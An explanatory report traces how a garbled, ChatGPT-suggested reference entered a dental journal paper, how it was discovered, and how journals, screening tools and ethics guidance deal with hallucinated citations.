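According to the dental paper, all three authors approved the submitted version, but they may not all have checked the references. Co-authors can easily assume that whoever added a reference has looked it up.

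### Elsevier's rules on AI and references

Elsevier had a rule on declaring AI use before the dental paper appeared. The wording was online by March 2025 in *Declaration of Generative AI in Scientific Writing*, a page for authors on the website of the Society for Vascular Surgery, whose journals Elsevier publishes. Authors had to disclose any use of generative AI "in the writing process" in a statement just before the reference list, and they were "ultimately responsible and accountable for the contents of the work".

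An author might not have thought that "the writing process" included looking for sources. Elsevier's current policy, *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, covers this explicitly. Authors may use AI tools to suggest sources, but they should always check those sources. They should also declare any AI tool they use to select, collate, generate or edit references. They should describe AI use in the research itself separately, in the methods section.

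Duane and colleagues described using ChatGPT in their research, but the PubMed Central text of their paper has no declaration about using AI to prepare the manuscript. In that text, the reference list comes directly after the conflict-of-interest statement. The publisher's version may include a declaration that is missing from PubMed Central's.

With a declaration, the editor and reviewers would have known that a chatbot had suggested some of the sources. The declaration alone would not have corrected entry 11, and it might not have led anyone to check the references, since the paper was about ChatGPT and already contained a warning about hallucinated references.

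The American Association of Dental Editors and Journalists (AADEJ) also expects authors to confirm the accuracy of the sources they cite, as part of their ethical duty to be truthful. Rules like these help only if authors follow them or someone else checks that they have.

### Editors and reviewers

An editor usually reads a submission to decide whether it suits the journal and is good enough to send to reviewers. Reviewers who know the subject then assess the methods, the originality and the conclusions. Joubert and Riedlinger describe this process at their own journal in *Integrity under pressure*, a 2026 editorial in the *Journal of Science Communication*. They ask reviewers to be vigilant about references, but acknowledge that peer review "is not designed to function as a forensic audit of reference lists".

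It is unclear how many people reviewed the dental paper or whether any of them looked at entry 11. They had little reason to, because the entry supports one sentence in the introduction, and the parts that needed expert judgement were the prompts and the carbon figures. Someone who studies research fraud would probably have recognised the preprint and wondered about the mention of *Nature*, but a specialist in sustainable dentistry might never have heard of the preprint.

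Small errors in references are also too common to cause alarm. Abbonato cites studies from before chatbots that found inaccuracies in 25% to 54% of references. A reviewer who noticed a wrong journal name could reasonably have attributed it to carelessness.

Reviewers in computer science have missed far more obvious false references. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that the AI conference had accepted. They work for GPTZero, which sells the tool they used, so they have an interest in showing that reviewers need it. They published 100 hallucinated references from 53 papers. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. One reference credited a paper to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another to "Firstname Lastname and Others". Several had arXiv numbers that ended in "XXXX".

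Jessica quotes a statement by the NeurIPS board that the conference instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. But the reviewers were busy, as submissions had more than doubled in five years, from 9,467 to 21,575.

Some of the 100 references were more like the Cabanac entry. One had the title and journal of a real *Nature Geoscience* article but a made-up DOI. Another had the same arXiv address as entry 18 in the dental paper, under a different false title that also mentioned few-shot learning. This makes it a little more likely that a chatbot wrote entry 18 as well.

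The NeurIPS list contains only what reviewers missed, so it can't be used to work out how much they caught. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) said in a statement that reviewers for its 2026 conference identified many non-existent references, and that the organisers rejected the submissions that contained them. The organisers then checked the final versions of the accepted papers and found over 100 more that cited non-existent works.

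### Copy-editing and automatic linking

After acceptance, a copy editor typically checks that the references follow the journal's style and that every citation number in the text has an entry in the list. Entry 11 has authors, a title, a journal and a year in the right order, so its form would not stand out.

Publishers also use software that compares each reference with a database of published works and adds a link when it finds a match. A reference without a match may still be correct, since many old books and reports have no DOI. The software can also link a reference to the wrong record.

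The authors may have supplied the bad DOI, but linking software could also have added it. The PubMed Central text doesn't show which, because it has no DOI for entry 11 or for any other journal article in the list. Given a title about tortured phrases, the name *Nature* and the year 2021, such software might have chosen *Nature*'s news item as the closest match. In that case, the chatbot might have got only the journal wrong.

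Elsevier and four other large publishers told Naddaf and Quill that they check references during screening and editing. It is unclear what those checks involved for the dental paper. Entry 11 would have passed a check of style and completeness, but a check of the DOI should have stopped it if the entry already included the DOI at that stage.

### Checking the entry by hand

Naddaf and Quill's feature includes a flow chart of how *Nature*'s news team checked suspicious references. The team first opened the link or DOI. If that did not lead to the publication, they searched the web for it, and if that failed too, they looked in the archive of the journal named in the reference. Entry 11 gives a different result at each step:

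| Step | Result for entry 11 | Does this expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the DOI | It does not lead to the preprint | Yes, if the checker reads the page that opens |
| Search the web for the title | The preprint appears, with the same authors and year | Only if the checker also compares the journal |
| Look in the journal's archive | *Nature* has no such article, only a news item with a different title | Yes |

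The order of the steps matters because the procedure ends as soon as the checker finds the publication. Entry 11 fails the first step but passes the second, so a checker who followed the flow chart exactly would never reach the third and would count the entry as acceptable.

This is reasonable for *Nature*, which was looking for references to works that do not exist. It is less useful for an editor who wants the printed details to be right, because the editor would have to open the DOI and compare the journal name even after finding the title. This takes a minute or two for one entry, but a journal with hundreds of submissions would have to do it thousands of times.

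Other false references would also pass a title search. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, gives an example in which the title is real and the conference is right, but every author is wrong and the page number is invalid.

### How screening software works

Screening software is designed to do these checks in bulk. It extracts the reference list from the manuscript, splits each entry into fields such as authors, title and journal, and searches scholarly databases for a matching record. It then scores the match and flags low-scoring entries for a person to check.

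Abbonato's CheckIfExist is a free tool of this kind. It first searches Crossref, a database of more than 140 million works with DOIs. If the best match scores below 70 out of 100 or some detail looks wrong, it also searches two other databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It compares titles in the same way as Sakai and colleagues. For a structured entry whose details mostly match, the formula is:

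score = (title + authors + journal + year) ÷ 4 + bonus − deductions

Each of the four details gets up to 100 points. The bonus for authors that several databases confirm is at most 10 points. The deductions include 20 points for a mismatched title and 10 to 20 for a mismatched journal.

Suppose the tool found the tortured phrases preprint and applied this formula to entry 11. Without its subtitle, the title would score about 50 points. The authors and year would score 100 each and the journal close to zero. The average would be about 62. After the deductions, the score would be below 50 even with the full bonus, so the tool should flag the entry.

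However, a correct reference to the preprint that only left out the subtitle would also lose points. By the same calculation, it would score 67.5 before any bonus. A tool strict enough to catch entry 11 will therefore also flag many harmless references.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, measured this trade-off. They took 104 references from three documents, checked them by hand, and found 33 with problems such as a false title, the wrong venue or a bad DOI. Then they ran five tools on the same references:

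| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged by mistake (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The two tools that caught the most bad references also flagged about half of the good ones. HalRef flagged good and bad references at almost the same rate, so on this test its warnings didn't help tell them apart. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document, so the percentages could change a lot with other papers.

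False alarms matter more in ordinary use, because most reference lists contain few bad entries or none. The dental paper has 23 references. If 22 were good, CheckIfExist would flag ten or eleven of those at the false-alarm rate in this test, along with the bad one. An editor would have to look up about half the list by hand, and might stop taking the warnings seriously.

Badalova and Mayr attribute the mistakes partly to errors in extracting references from PDF files and partly to gaps in the databases. Naddaf and Quill found that differences in how journals format references had also caused errors in Grounded AI's commercial software. They looked at the 100 publications that the software had ranked as most suspicious out of more than 4,000. In 65 of these, at least one cited work did not seem to exist. In 22 the works were genuine, and 13 cases remained unclear.

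Some tools try to separate invented references from technical faults, but garbled references can look like either. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) classes an unmatched reference as a broken link if its DOI is dead. Otherwise, it classes the reference as a probable fault in reading the entry if the match score is 25% or more, and as a probable invention if the score is lower. Entry 11's title half matches that of a real paper, and the entry's DOI may be dead, so it could easily be classed as a broken link or a reading fault, the two harmless categories.

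### Screening in practice

The largest published example is the screening of submissions to ICLR 2026, another major AI conference. GPTZero first checked 300 of about 20,000 submissions, then worked with the conference's program chairs on a wider check. Its software checked more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for human review. The flags included titles that matched no known publication, broken DOIs and works credited to people who had nothing to do with them. The chairs told Naddaf and Quill that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references.

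According to ICLR (2026), the chairs themselves looked at every reference the software flagged, and at least three people reviewed each affected paper. The chairs rejected the papers with confirmed hallucinations and allowed appeals, but declined to tell *Nature* how many they had rejected. Without this number, nobody outside the conference can work out how often the flags were right.

GPTZero's own figures are also one-sided. Shmatko and colleagues say the tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed references and acknowledge a higher rate of false alarms, but they don't give that rate. The tool flags anything it cannot find online, including genuine archive documents and unpublished works.

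Alison Johnston, a political scientist at Oregon State University, is co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* (Taylor & Francis). She checks the reference lists of submissions with iThenticate, a plagiarism detector that many journals already have. Other papers have usually cited a genuine source in nearly the same words, so the detector finds a close match. An unusual or partial match suggests that something in the reference has changed, so she checks that reference by hand. In January 2026 she rejected 25% of some 100 submissions because of fake references. She had not made such checks before 2025.

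Her method might have picked out entry 11, because papers that cite the preprint correctly would not name *Nature* as the journal. It also needs an editor willing to follow up each partial match. The 25% figure comes from a single month at one journal, so it would be a mistake to apply it to dentistry.

The publisher Frontiers checks submitted manuscripts with its own AI tool. Elena Vicario, its head of research integrity, said about 5% show potential problems with references. These problems include irrelevant and retracted sources as well as hallucinated ones, and some flagged references turn out to be fine. The figure is much broader than Johnston's, which covers only submissions she rejected for fake references.

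Cabanac and the CNRS developed bibCheck, a tool that checks whether a reference matches an existing work or a retracted one. It is free for CNRS scientists. Authors can use such a tool before they submit, when mistakes are easiest to fix. An existence check could still pass a garbled reference like entry 11, because the work behind it exists and has not been retracted.

Checks before publication probably stop many false references. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI said that his company's tool flags about ten times as many potential problems in submissions as in published papers, which he takes as a sign that publishers catch a large share of them. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and the difference could also arise if papers with careless references are weak in other ways and journals reject them without noticing the references.

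### What has Elsevier introduced since?

In March 2026, the month the journal corrected the dental paper, Elsevier extended a screening tool called Check Integrity to nearly 2,000 of its journals. The announcement, *Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility* (2026), gives unauthorised changes of authorship and editors' conflicts of interest as examples of what the tool detects. Specialists then assess what the tool flags. The announcement does not mention references, so there is no reason to think the tool would have caught entry 11.

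The June 2026 AI policy also warns that fabricated references may lead to rejection. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) summarised the changes for Elsevier's authors in August.

The policy also lists how Elsevier's staff use AI, including to check submissions for research integrity and to search the final paper for inaccuracies. Either check could include looking up each reference, but the policy does not describe such a step.

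## How did the false reference come to light?

The false reference came to light through an automatic notification from Google Scholar. Naddaf and Quill don't mention anyone who noticed the error before Cabanac did.

### How Google Scholar matched the entry

Google Scholar is a citation index, a record of which papers cite which. In Tay's account, such an index collects papers, extracts their references, tries to match each reference to a work it already holds, and adds up the matches to get citation counts. Programs called parsers extract the references, according to *How does Google Scholar indexing work?*, a help page from Scholastica, which runs a publishing platform for journals.

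Matching references to works is hard because authors abbreviate journal names, misspell surnames and leave out details. Requiring a near-perfect match causes the software to miss citations to real works, while accepting rough matches credits some works with citations that belong to other works or to none. Google accepts some uncertainty and marks an article's citation count when some of the citations may not belong to that article.

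According to Google Scholar's help page, researchers who want citation notifications create a profile that lists their publications, then click "Follow" and tick a box for new citations. Google emails them when a newly published article cites any work in the profile. They can also follow individual articles.

Entry 11 should have been easy to match because its authors, year and main title were correct. The false journal name probably made little difference. Google Scholar groups different versions of the same work, according to its *Publisher Support* page, and many preprints later become journal articles, so a *Nature* version of a 2021 preprint would not be unusual. This is an inference from the entry's contents, since Google doesn't specify in its help pages how close a match has to be.

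If this explanation is right, the false reference was discovered because most of its details were correct. If the chatbot had also invented the title, the software would have found no match in Cabanac's profile, and he probably would not have received a notification.

### Cabanac's reaction and the PubPeer report

Cabanac did not expect a dental journal to cite him, because his research rarely has anything to do with dentistry. He told Naddaf and Quill that the entry left him "very surprised", and he immediately suspected that an AI had hallucinated it.

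The dental subject was a fairly weak clue that the reference was false, because a paper about ChatGPT in any field might reasonably cite work on machine-generated text. The entry itself was strong evidence, and Cabanac could judge it at a glance because he knew that no journal had published the preprint. His surprise at being cited in a dental paper may have led him to look at the entry, whereas a citation from a computer science paper might have seemed too ordinary to check.

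Naddaf and Quill do not quote Cabanac's PubPeer comment or say whether he also wrote to the journal. PubPeer comments appear on a public page about the paper, where the authors can answer an objection and other readers can check it. The site is independent of the journals, so a comment there does not oblige an editor to investigate, reply or change the paper, and an editor who doesn't follow the site may never see it. The correction came about two months after his report, but it isn't clear how the journal learned of the problem.

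Other people use PubPeer to report bad references in bulk. Michał Wójcik, who has just completed a PhD in neuroscience in Berlin, samples references from Crossref and uses Python tools to look for mismatched details. He has found more than 500 papers with DOIs that lead nowhere or to the wrong work, checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer. This method does not require anyone to recognise their own name. It could also have found entry 11, provided the data the publisher sent to Crossref included the bad DOI.

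### How other people found false references

Two months before Cabanac's discovery, a paper criticising PubPeer turned out to contain false references naming some of the best-known people in research integrity. The paper, published in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* on 13 November 2025, credited Ivan Oransky with a non-existent *Nature* article. It also credited Elisabeth Bik, who is known for finding manipulated images in papers, with a 2016 piece for the news site STAT, "The dark side of post-publication peer review". The web page *Do you notice anything unusual or potentially problematic with this reference list?* reproduces both entries, and its author notes that many of the experts named in the list have publicly denied writing the works.

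According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025), the site heard about the paper through a tip, and dozens of comments soon appeared on PubPeer. Some of the links were wrong, as were the titles. The DOI for a supposed article by John Ioannidis of Stanford led to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips, and the DOI for one by David Vaux, a molecular biologist, led to an interview with a different scientist. The journal's editor-in-chief, who was also the paper's last author, said that two of his co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes and that this had caused problems. Within a week the journal had put a note of concern on the article.

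These references were very likely to be noticed because the paper was about PubPeer. People who use PubPeer read it, and several found their own names in the reference list. Few papers have readers who know the cited authors' work so well, and a dental paper on carbon footprints is not one of them.

Ben Williamson, who studies education and technology at the University of Edinburgh, found a false reference to himself while working as a journal editor. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript submitted to his journal in December 2025. It cited "Education governance and datafication" as a 2021 article by him in the *European Educational Research Journal*, with volume and page numbers. He had published in that journal and worked on the subjects in the title, but he had never written the article.

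He then searched the web for the title and found it again with different details. This version was dated 2022 and listed Nelli Piattoeva as his co-author and *Education and Information Technologies* as the journal. The two have written together, but not this article and not for that journal. On Google Scholar, he found that other papers were citing it too. This is the non-existent paper with 43 citations that Tay used to test ChatGPT. Williamson also discussed it with *The Observer* in March 2026, and the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026), a notice about the interview, calls it a "phantom article".

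Copying from one paper to another can explain only part of the false reference's spread. According to an analysis of the reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, chatbots combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Two authors who have never seen each other's papers could therefore get much the same false reference from a chatbot. This would also explain why the journal and year vary while the title stays the same.

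Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, learned of the false reference to her work when the editor-in-chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed her on 31 March 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). The editor told her that an article in the journal had falsely cited her and five other scholars, apologised, and said the journal had retracted the article. Richardson praised the editor for taking the extra step of contacting her, and said she suspected that most hallucinated citations are never discovered.

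Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, discovered false references after a psychologist asked for help finding two sources cited in a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* paper on mental health after bowel surgery. Waite told Retraction Watch that recent articles are usually easy to find, so she looked up the journal issues in which these two should have appeared. Those issues contained different articles. She then searched for the rest of the list and found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist. The paper's author said that she had submitted the wrong draft by mistake, and that AI tools she had used while drafting had introduced the false references.

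Of these discoveries, only Waite's began with somebody trying to read the sources. That approach would have exposed any non-existent reference, whoever the supposed author was, but it might have missed entry 11, because a search for that title leads to the genuine preprint.

### What the cited authors cannot see

A researcher can only recognise a false reference that uses their name. Many hallucinated references name nobody real, so nobody receives a warning about them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, linked author names in arXiv papers' references to profiles of real researchers. They compared references from before and after LLMs came into wide use to separate the effect of hallucinations from that of ordinary errors. Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher.

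When the names belonged to real people, those people tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. Prominent researchers are perhaps more likely to have a Google Scholar profile, but they also receive more notifications and have more reason to ignore them.

Even a real name in a false reference may not lead to a notification, because Google's emails are about works in the researcher's profile, and a work that doesn't exist is not normally in anyone's profile. Oransky could have turned on every notification and still received no email from Google about his supposed *Nature* article. *Testing Our Foundations* has a reference with a real title and the wrong authors. If Google Scholar matched that reference by its title, it would notify the real authors, who might welcome the extra citation, and not the prominent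 scholars whose names were misused.

### Records for works that do not exist

Google Scholar can also make a false reference look more genuine. When its software cannot match a reference to any document, it sometimes creates a record from the reference alone. The record has the label "[CITATION]" before its title, which means the full text is not accessible through Google Scholar, according to Koç University's *google scholar citations* guide. The record usually has no link to a text and no abstract, but it does have a citation count.

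These records are useful because many real works exist only in print or on sites that Google doesn't index. Tay has some for his own blog posts, which scholarly papers have cited. But the software has only the reference, so it cannot distinguish an old printed report from a work that a chatbot made up. Tay suspects that Google creates a record only after several papers have cited the same work. If so, the first paper to cite a non-existent work doesn't produce a record, and the error has already spread to other papers by the time a record appears.

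Many researchers assume that a paper listed in Google Scholar exists, according to Information Matters. Someone who finds the record may cite the paper, which raises its citation count and makes the record more convincing. The paper's details can also reach library systems, which may offer readers a button to request a copy. Tay points out that two other large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, do not appear to create records for references they cannot match.

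Such records also make it harder to study the problem. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar had a clear match for it or if several papers had cited a work with the same title. The article attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva could have met the second condition. Even so, since 2024 there has been a steep rise in the share of references that matched no real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as references in other papers.

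People were spreading non-existent references well before chatbots. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, traced a non-existent article that had nearly 400 citations. Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor, had found it in an Elsevier journal's guidelines for authors. *GhostCite* gives a more recent example from AI research, an invalid reference to a 2020 conference paper. The reference appeared in 16 papers at three leading conferences and had 220 citations in Google Scholar. In another case, a paper at a top conference contained a reference with incorrect details, and later papers copied the mistake. Anyone who copies a faulty reference has probably not opened the source.

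### Sneaked references and citation counts

Universities and funders often use citation counts to judge researchers, so a false citation can give someone unearned credit. Cabanac had already studied one way people do this deliberately. When a publisher registers an article's DOI with Crossref, it can include the reference list in the metadata, which is structured information about the article for computers to use. Other databases then count citations from the metadata rather than the article itself.

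In *Sneaked references*, Besançon, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2023) found that some metadata listed references that were not in the articles, so nobody could have found them by reading the articles. Three journals from one publisher had at least 5,978 such references out of 65,836 (9%), and these mainly benefited two authors.

It is still unclear how common the practice is. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025), a follow-up study, says it may be very limited and suggests looking for the journals and authors that gain most from erroneous references, which could help to separate manipulation from honest mistakes.

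Entry 11 was a different kind of error, since it was visible in the paper and there is no sign that anyone meant to inflate a citation count. If Google Scholar matched it to the preprint, it added one citation to a work that had little to do with the citing sentence. One citation hardly matters, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such errors do not cancel out, because hallucinated references favour researchers who are already prominent. They found signs of the same bias in the genuine references of papers that also contained hallucinated ones. Chatbots may therefore be shifting credit towards well-known researchers even when the works they suggest are real, which checks for false references would not detect.

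## How did the journal respond, and was a correction enough?

The *International Dental Journal* corrected the paper in March 2026, about two months after Cabanac's PubPeer report, so that entry 11 cites his preprint. Naddaf and Quill are the only source for this. They don't give the exact date or quote a correction notice, so it is unclear whether the journal told readers that a chatbot had suggested the entry. PubMed Central has the uncorrected version, so people who read the paper there may still see *Nature* named as the journal.

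Readers told only that a journal name has changed will probably assume a typing error, but a notice disclosing that a chatbot was involved gives them a reason to check the other 22 entries. In 2025 Cabanac and four colleagues published an article on stealth corrections, in which a journal alters a published paper without telling anyone. Resnik and Hosseini (2026) cite that article in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, call the practice unethical and ask publishers to make their corrections openly. Naddaf and Quill don't suggest that the dental journal hid its change.

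### Duane's explanation

Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to "help identify potentially relevant references" and had independently checked all of them. He said a corrupted version of one had then entered the manuscript by accident during drafting, but that it did not affect the paper's conclusions.

He is right about the conclusions. Neither the carbon figures nor the recommendation to use the third prompt depends on entry 11. The abstract lists hallucinations among the method's limitations, but the source for that point is entry 10, which is genuine.

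It is harder to accept that the authors verified every reference ChatGPT suggested. Someone could have introduced an error into a correct reference after checking it, which would explain the bad DOI but not why the source doesn't fit the sentence that cites it. Anyone who read the preprint's abstract with that sentence in mind should have noticed the mismatch.

Perhaps "verified" meant only that the authors had confirmed the paper existed, or perhaps the citation moved from a neighbouring sentence during editing. Duane's statement could be true either way, but the checking he described would not have been enough to protect the reader.

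The word "corrupted" also leaves some doubt about whether the false journal and DOI came from ChatGPT or from later editing. A saved chat or a dated draft would probably settle this, but the authors have not published either.

Entry 18 gives a false title for the survey that is also listed as entry 19. This contradicts Duane's statement only if ChatGPT suggested entry 18 too. Naddaf and Quill mention no change to entry 18 in March.

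### What the correction did not fix

David Resnik is a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and Mohammad Hosseini studies research ethics at Northwestern University. They divide problematic AI references into three types and illustrate each with an example involving the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. They call a reference "hallucinated" only if the work it cites does not exist.

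| Type | Kuhn example | Entry 11 in January | Entry 11 after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bibliometrically incorrect: a real work with minor errors in its details | *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* by "Tomas" Kuhn, dated 1963 instead of 1962 | Yes, although a false claim of publication in *Nature* is hardly minor | No |
| Contextually inaccurate: a real work, misread or taken out of context | The same book, cited for a claim about ethical standards that it does not contain | Yes | Yes, if the sentence is unchanged |
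| Hallucinated: no such work | A 1998 book on the ethics of science that Kuhn never wrote | No | No |

The correction therefore left the mismatch between the cited source and the sentence citing it. Resnik and Hosseini cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas, who found that almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate. In roughly half of those, the source did not support the claim at all. About one quotation in twelve has this fault, so the error remaining in entry 11 is common and can occur without a chatbot.

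Hosseini, quoted in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), called AI-generated references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete a "bigger and more important problem" than wholly invented ones. He thought researchers were far from being able to detect these flawed references.

The journal could have asked the authors for a source on how ChatGPT handles environmental data. If they had none, they could have cut the sentence or presented it as their own opinion, since nothing later in the paper relies on it.

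### When do journals correct, warn or retract?

Many journals follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation that advises editors and publishers. On 4 September 2025, COPE published a new version of its guidance on retractions and separate guidance on expressions of concern. *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describes retraction as a way to correct the literature and warn readers about articles so seriously flawed that nobody can rely on their findings. The flaws may come from honest mistakes or misconduct, and the purpose of a retraction is not to punish the authors.

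Kristin Inman, who manages publication ethics at the American Physiological Society, turned the guidance into a decision chart for Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. The chart is hers and not an official COPE document, but it puts the three responses side by side:

| Response | When it applies | The dental paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error that does not affect the conclusions and has no link to misconduct | Fits entry 11 |
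| Expression of concern | Significant and credible concerns, but inconclusive evidence | Could have applied while the journal checked the other references |
| Retraction | Clear evidence of unreliable findings, misrepresentation or misconduct, among other grounds | No clear evidence of these |

COPE lists "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)" as a kind of misrepresentation that can be grounds for retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The PubMed Central text does not disclose that ChatGPT helped to find sources, so an editor who read the guideline literally could treat the omission as grounds for retraction.

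That reading seems too harsh. COPE lists undisclosed AI beside fraud, identity theft and fictitious authorship, which suggests that it means serious deception. Elsevier's rule at the time was also unclear about searches for sources. Retracting a paper on this ground would be hard to justify when readers can recalculate its main figures themselves.

COPE also advises editors to publish an expression of concern if they need "some time (eg several months)" to resolve a credible concern, and not to delay a retraction because the authors are slow to cooperate or an institution is still investigating. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the organisation had set no deadline because cases take such different lengths of time. Andrew Grey, a researcher in Auckland whose work has led journals to retract many papers, found this too vague and wanted journals to publish a notice within a few weeks of deciding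 to retract.

The dental journal took about two months, which is close to when COPE would recommend a warning, called an expression of concern. Such a notice can be followed by a correction, a retraction or no change, or it can stay in place permanently if the editor cannot settle the matter.

### How strict should a journal be?

Cabanac wants a stricter approach. He told Naddaf and Quill that a paper with hallucinated references should not be in the literature and compared it to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". He thinks publishers must promptly issue an expression of concern and then assess whether to correct or retract. For the dental paper, this would have meant a public warning in January or soon after, but Naddaf and Quill don't mention one.

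The comparison with a plane is a good argument for checking the whole list after finding a false reference. An engineer who finds one bolt missing will check the others before the plane flies again. The comparison fits entry 11 itself less well, because none of the paper's results depended on that entry. An expression of concern also casts public suspicion on authors who may have made one harmless mistake. The journal could have checked all 23 references in a day and gone straight to the right notice.

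Hosseini calls for at least a public correction, even if the false reference does not affect the findings and the authors disclosed their use of AI as the journal required. This seems right, since other researchers may copy the reference or waste time looking for the source, and a correction takes a journal little effort.

Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, said the publisher corrects a paper with a false reference if the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. He said such references more often reflect wider problems with the content.

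The dental paper does well on reliability because it includes its prompts, emission factors and test data. It is harder to judge on documentation, because Duane has explained the error in general terms but it is unclear whether he gave the journal any records.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, go much further. According to Retraction Watch, they argued in *The Lancet* that journals should retract papers with hallucinated references. They reasoned that authors take responsibility for everything in a paper and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully. The second reason is deterrence, which is hard to reconcile with COPE's position that a retraction is not a punishment. Authors can also be responsible for a mistake that doesn't make their results wrong.

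A better argument for retraction is that a false reference is evidence about how the authors worked. One reader commented on the Retraction Watch article that fabricated references prove that authors have not read the works they cite. This is true when the cited work does not exist, and it gives readers a reason to doubt any part of the paper that they cannot check. The argument is weaker when a reference is garbled, because the authors could have read the real work and written down the wrong details.

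Resnik thinks the decision depends on how much the reference supports the study's results. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the analysis that Bauchner and Rivara were commenting on, holds a similar view. He would retract a paper if false references were central to its conclusions, and gave the example of a paper in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. He prefers a correction for one or two incidental references. This disagreement affects most of the papers his team identified, since 91% of them had only one or two fabricated references.

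On the facts available, a correction was the right response to entry 11. Nobody has shown that the results are unreliable, and even Bauchner and Rivara's rule may not apply, because the cited work exists. But the correction was incomplete if it changed only the details of that entry. The journal should also have dealt with the unsupported sentence and the false title in entry 18.

### What happened to similar papers?

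| Paper | Faulty references | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and dental carbon footprints, *International Dental Journal* | Entry 11 garbled and entry 18 with a false title, out of 23 | Correction to entry 11 after about two months |
| Criticism of PubPeer, *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* | 5 of 17 apparently non-existent, 3 more with wrong DOIs or links | Editor's note after six days, then no update for a year |
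| Mental health after bowel surgery, *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* | 12 of 14 non-existent | Springer Nature was still investigating in March 2026 |
| Editorial on academic freedom, *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | At least 9 of 31 non-existent or with the wrong journal or authors | Retraction after about six months |
| Comparison of teaching methods, *PLOS ONE* | 18 of 76 non-existent | Retraction in 2024 |

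The *DARU* paper credited Ivan Oransky with a *Nature* article he never wrote. Its last author, Mohammad Abdollahi, is also the journal's editor-in-chief. He told Retraction Watch that he had been "really blind to the submission process" and that the journal was trying to find out what had happened. Maria Hodges, a publishing director at Springer Nature, called the case complex and pointed out that an external party owns the journal.

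The editor's note of 19 November 2025 said only that the editor-in-chief was aware of concerns and would act "as appropriate" after an investigation. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* appears with a later headline saying that the journal had not updated the article after a year. Under COPE's guidance, the editor makes the final decision on a retraction unless compromised or affected by a conflict of interest. An editor who wrote the paper clearly has a conflict of interest, so someone else should decide.

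The bowel surgery paper shows the risk of correcting a paper by replacing its references. Its author told Retraction Watch she had submitted the wrong draft and that a brain injury had contributed to the oversight. She supplied a new list of 21 sources, but the site's reporters could verify only four. She then supplied another list, this time with 25 sources that all appeared to be real. She said she had changed only the references and left every claim in the article as it was.

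She also said she had used published literature throughout the five years she spent on the article, and the claims may well be correct. But if almost the entire reference list can change while the text stays the same, readers cannot tell which sources she relied on. The dental correction raises the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. However, the title and authors in entry 11 already pointed to the preprint, so the journal was repairing an existing reference rather than finding a new one.

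The two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy wrote the retracted editorial. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes real scholars credited with articles they had not written. Taylor & Francis asked the authors for details that would verify the references, found that their replies did not address the concerns, and retracted the article on 12 November 2026, according to a list of stories headed by Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

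This is close to Graf's test, although he works for a different publisher. The authors could not account for the references, so the article was pulled. An opinion piece also has no measurements for readers to recheck, so a false source can damage it more than entry 11 damaged a paper based on arithmetic.

Retractions can also be slow. In *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement*, Stephen Vainker complains that the British Educational Research Association took nine months to retract a paper with 21 fake references. He had reported suspect papers to the association, which by then had retracted 19 articles from its main journal. Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic* covers his allegation that three more of the association's journals still contain suspect work. These claims come from one critic, and the title of his post shows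 his low opinion of the association.

Papers retracted because of false references are difficult to count because retraction notices often list several faults. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI attributed 23% of its 2025 retractions to ethical violations involving citations. Most of these involved citation manipulation, and MDPI said only that "some" of the articles had irrelevant or non-existent references.

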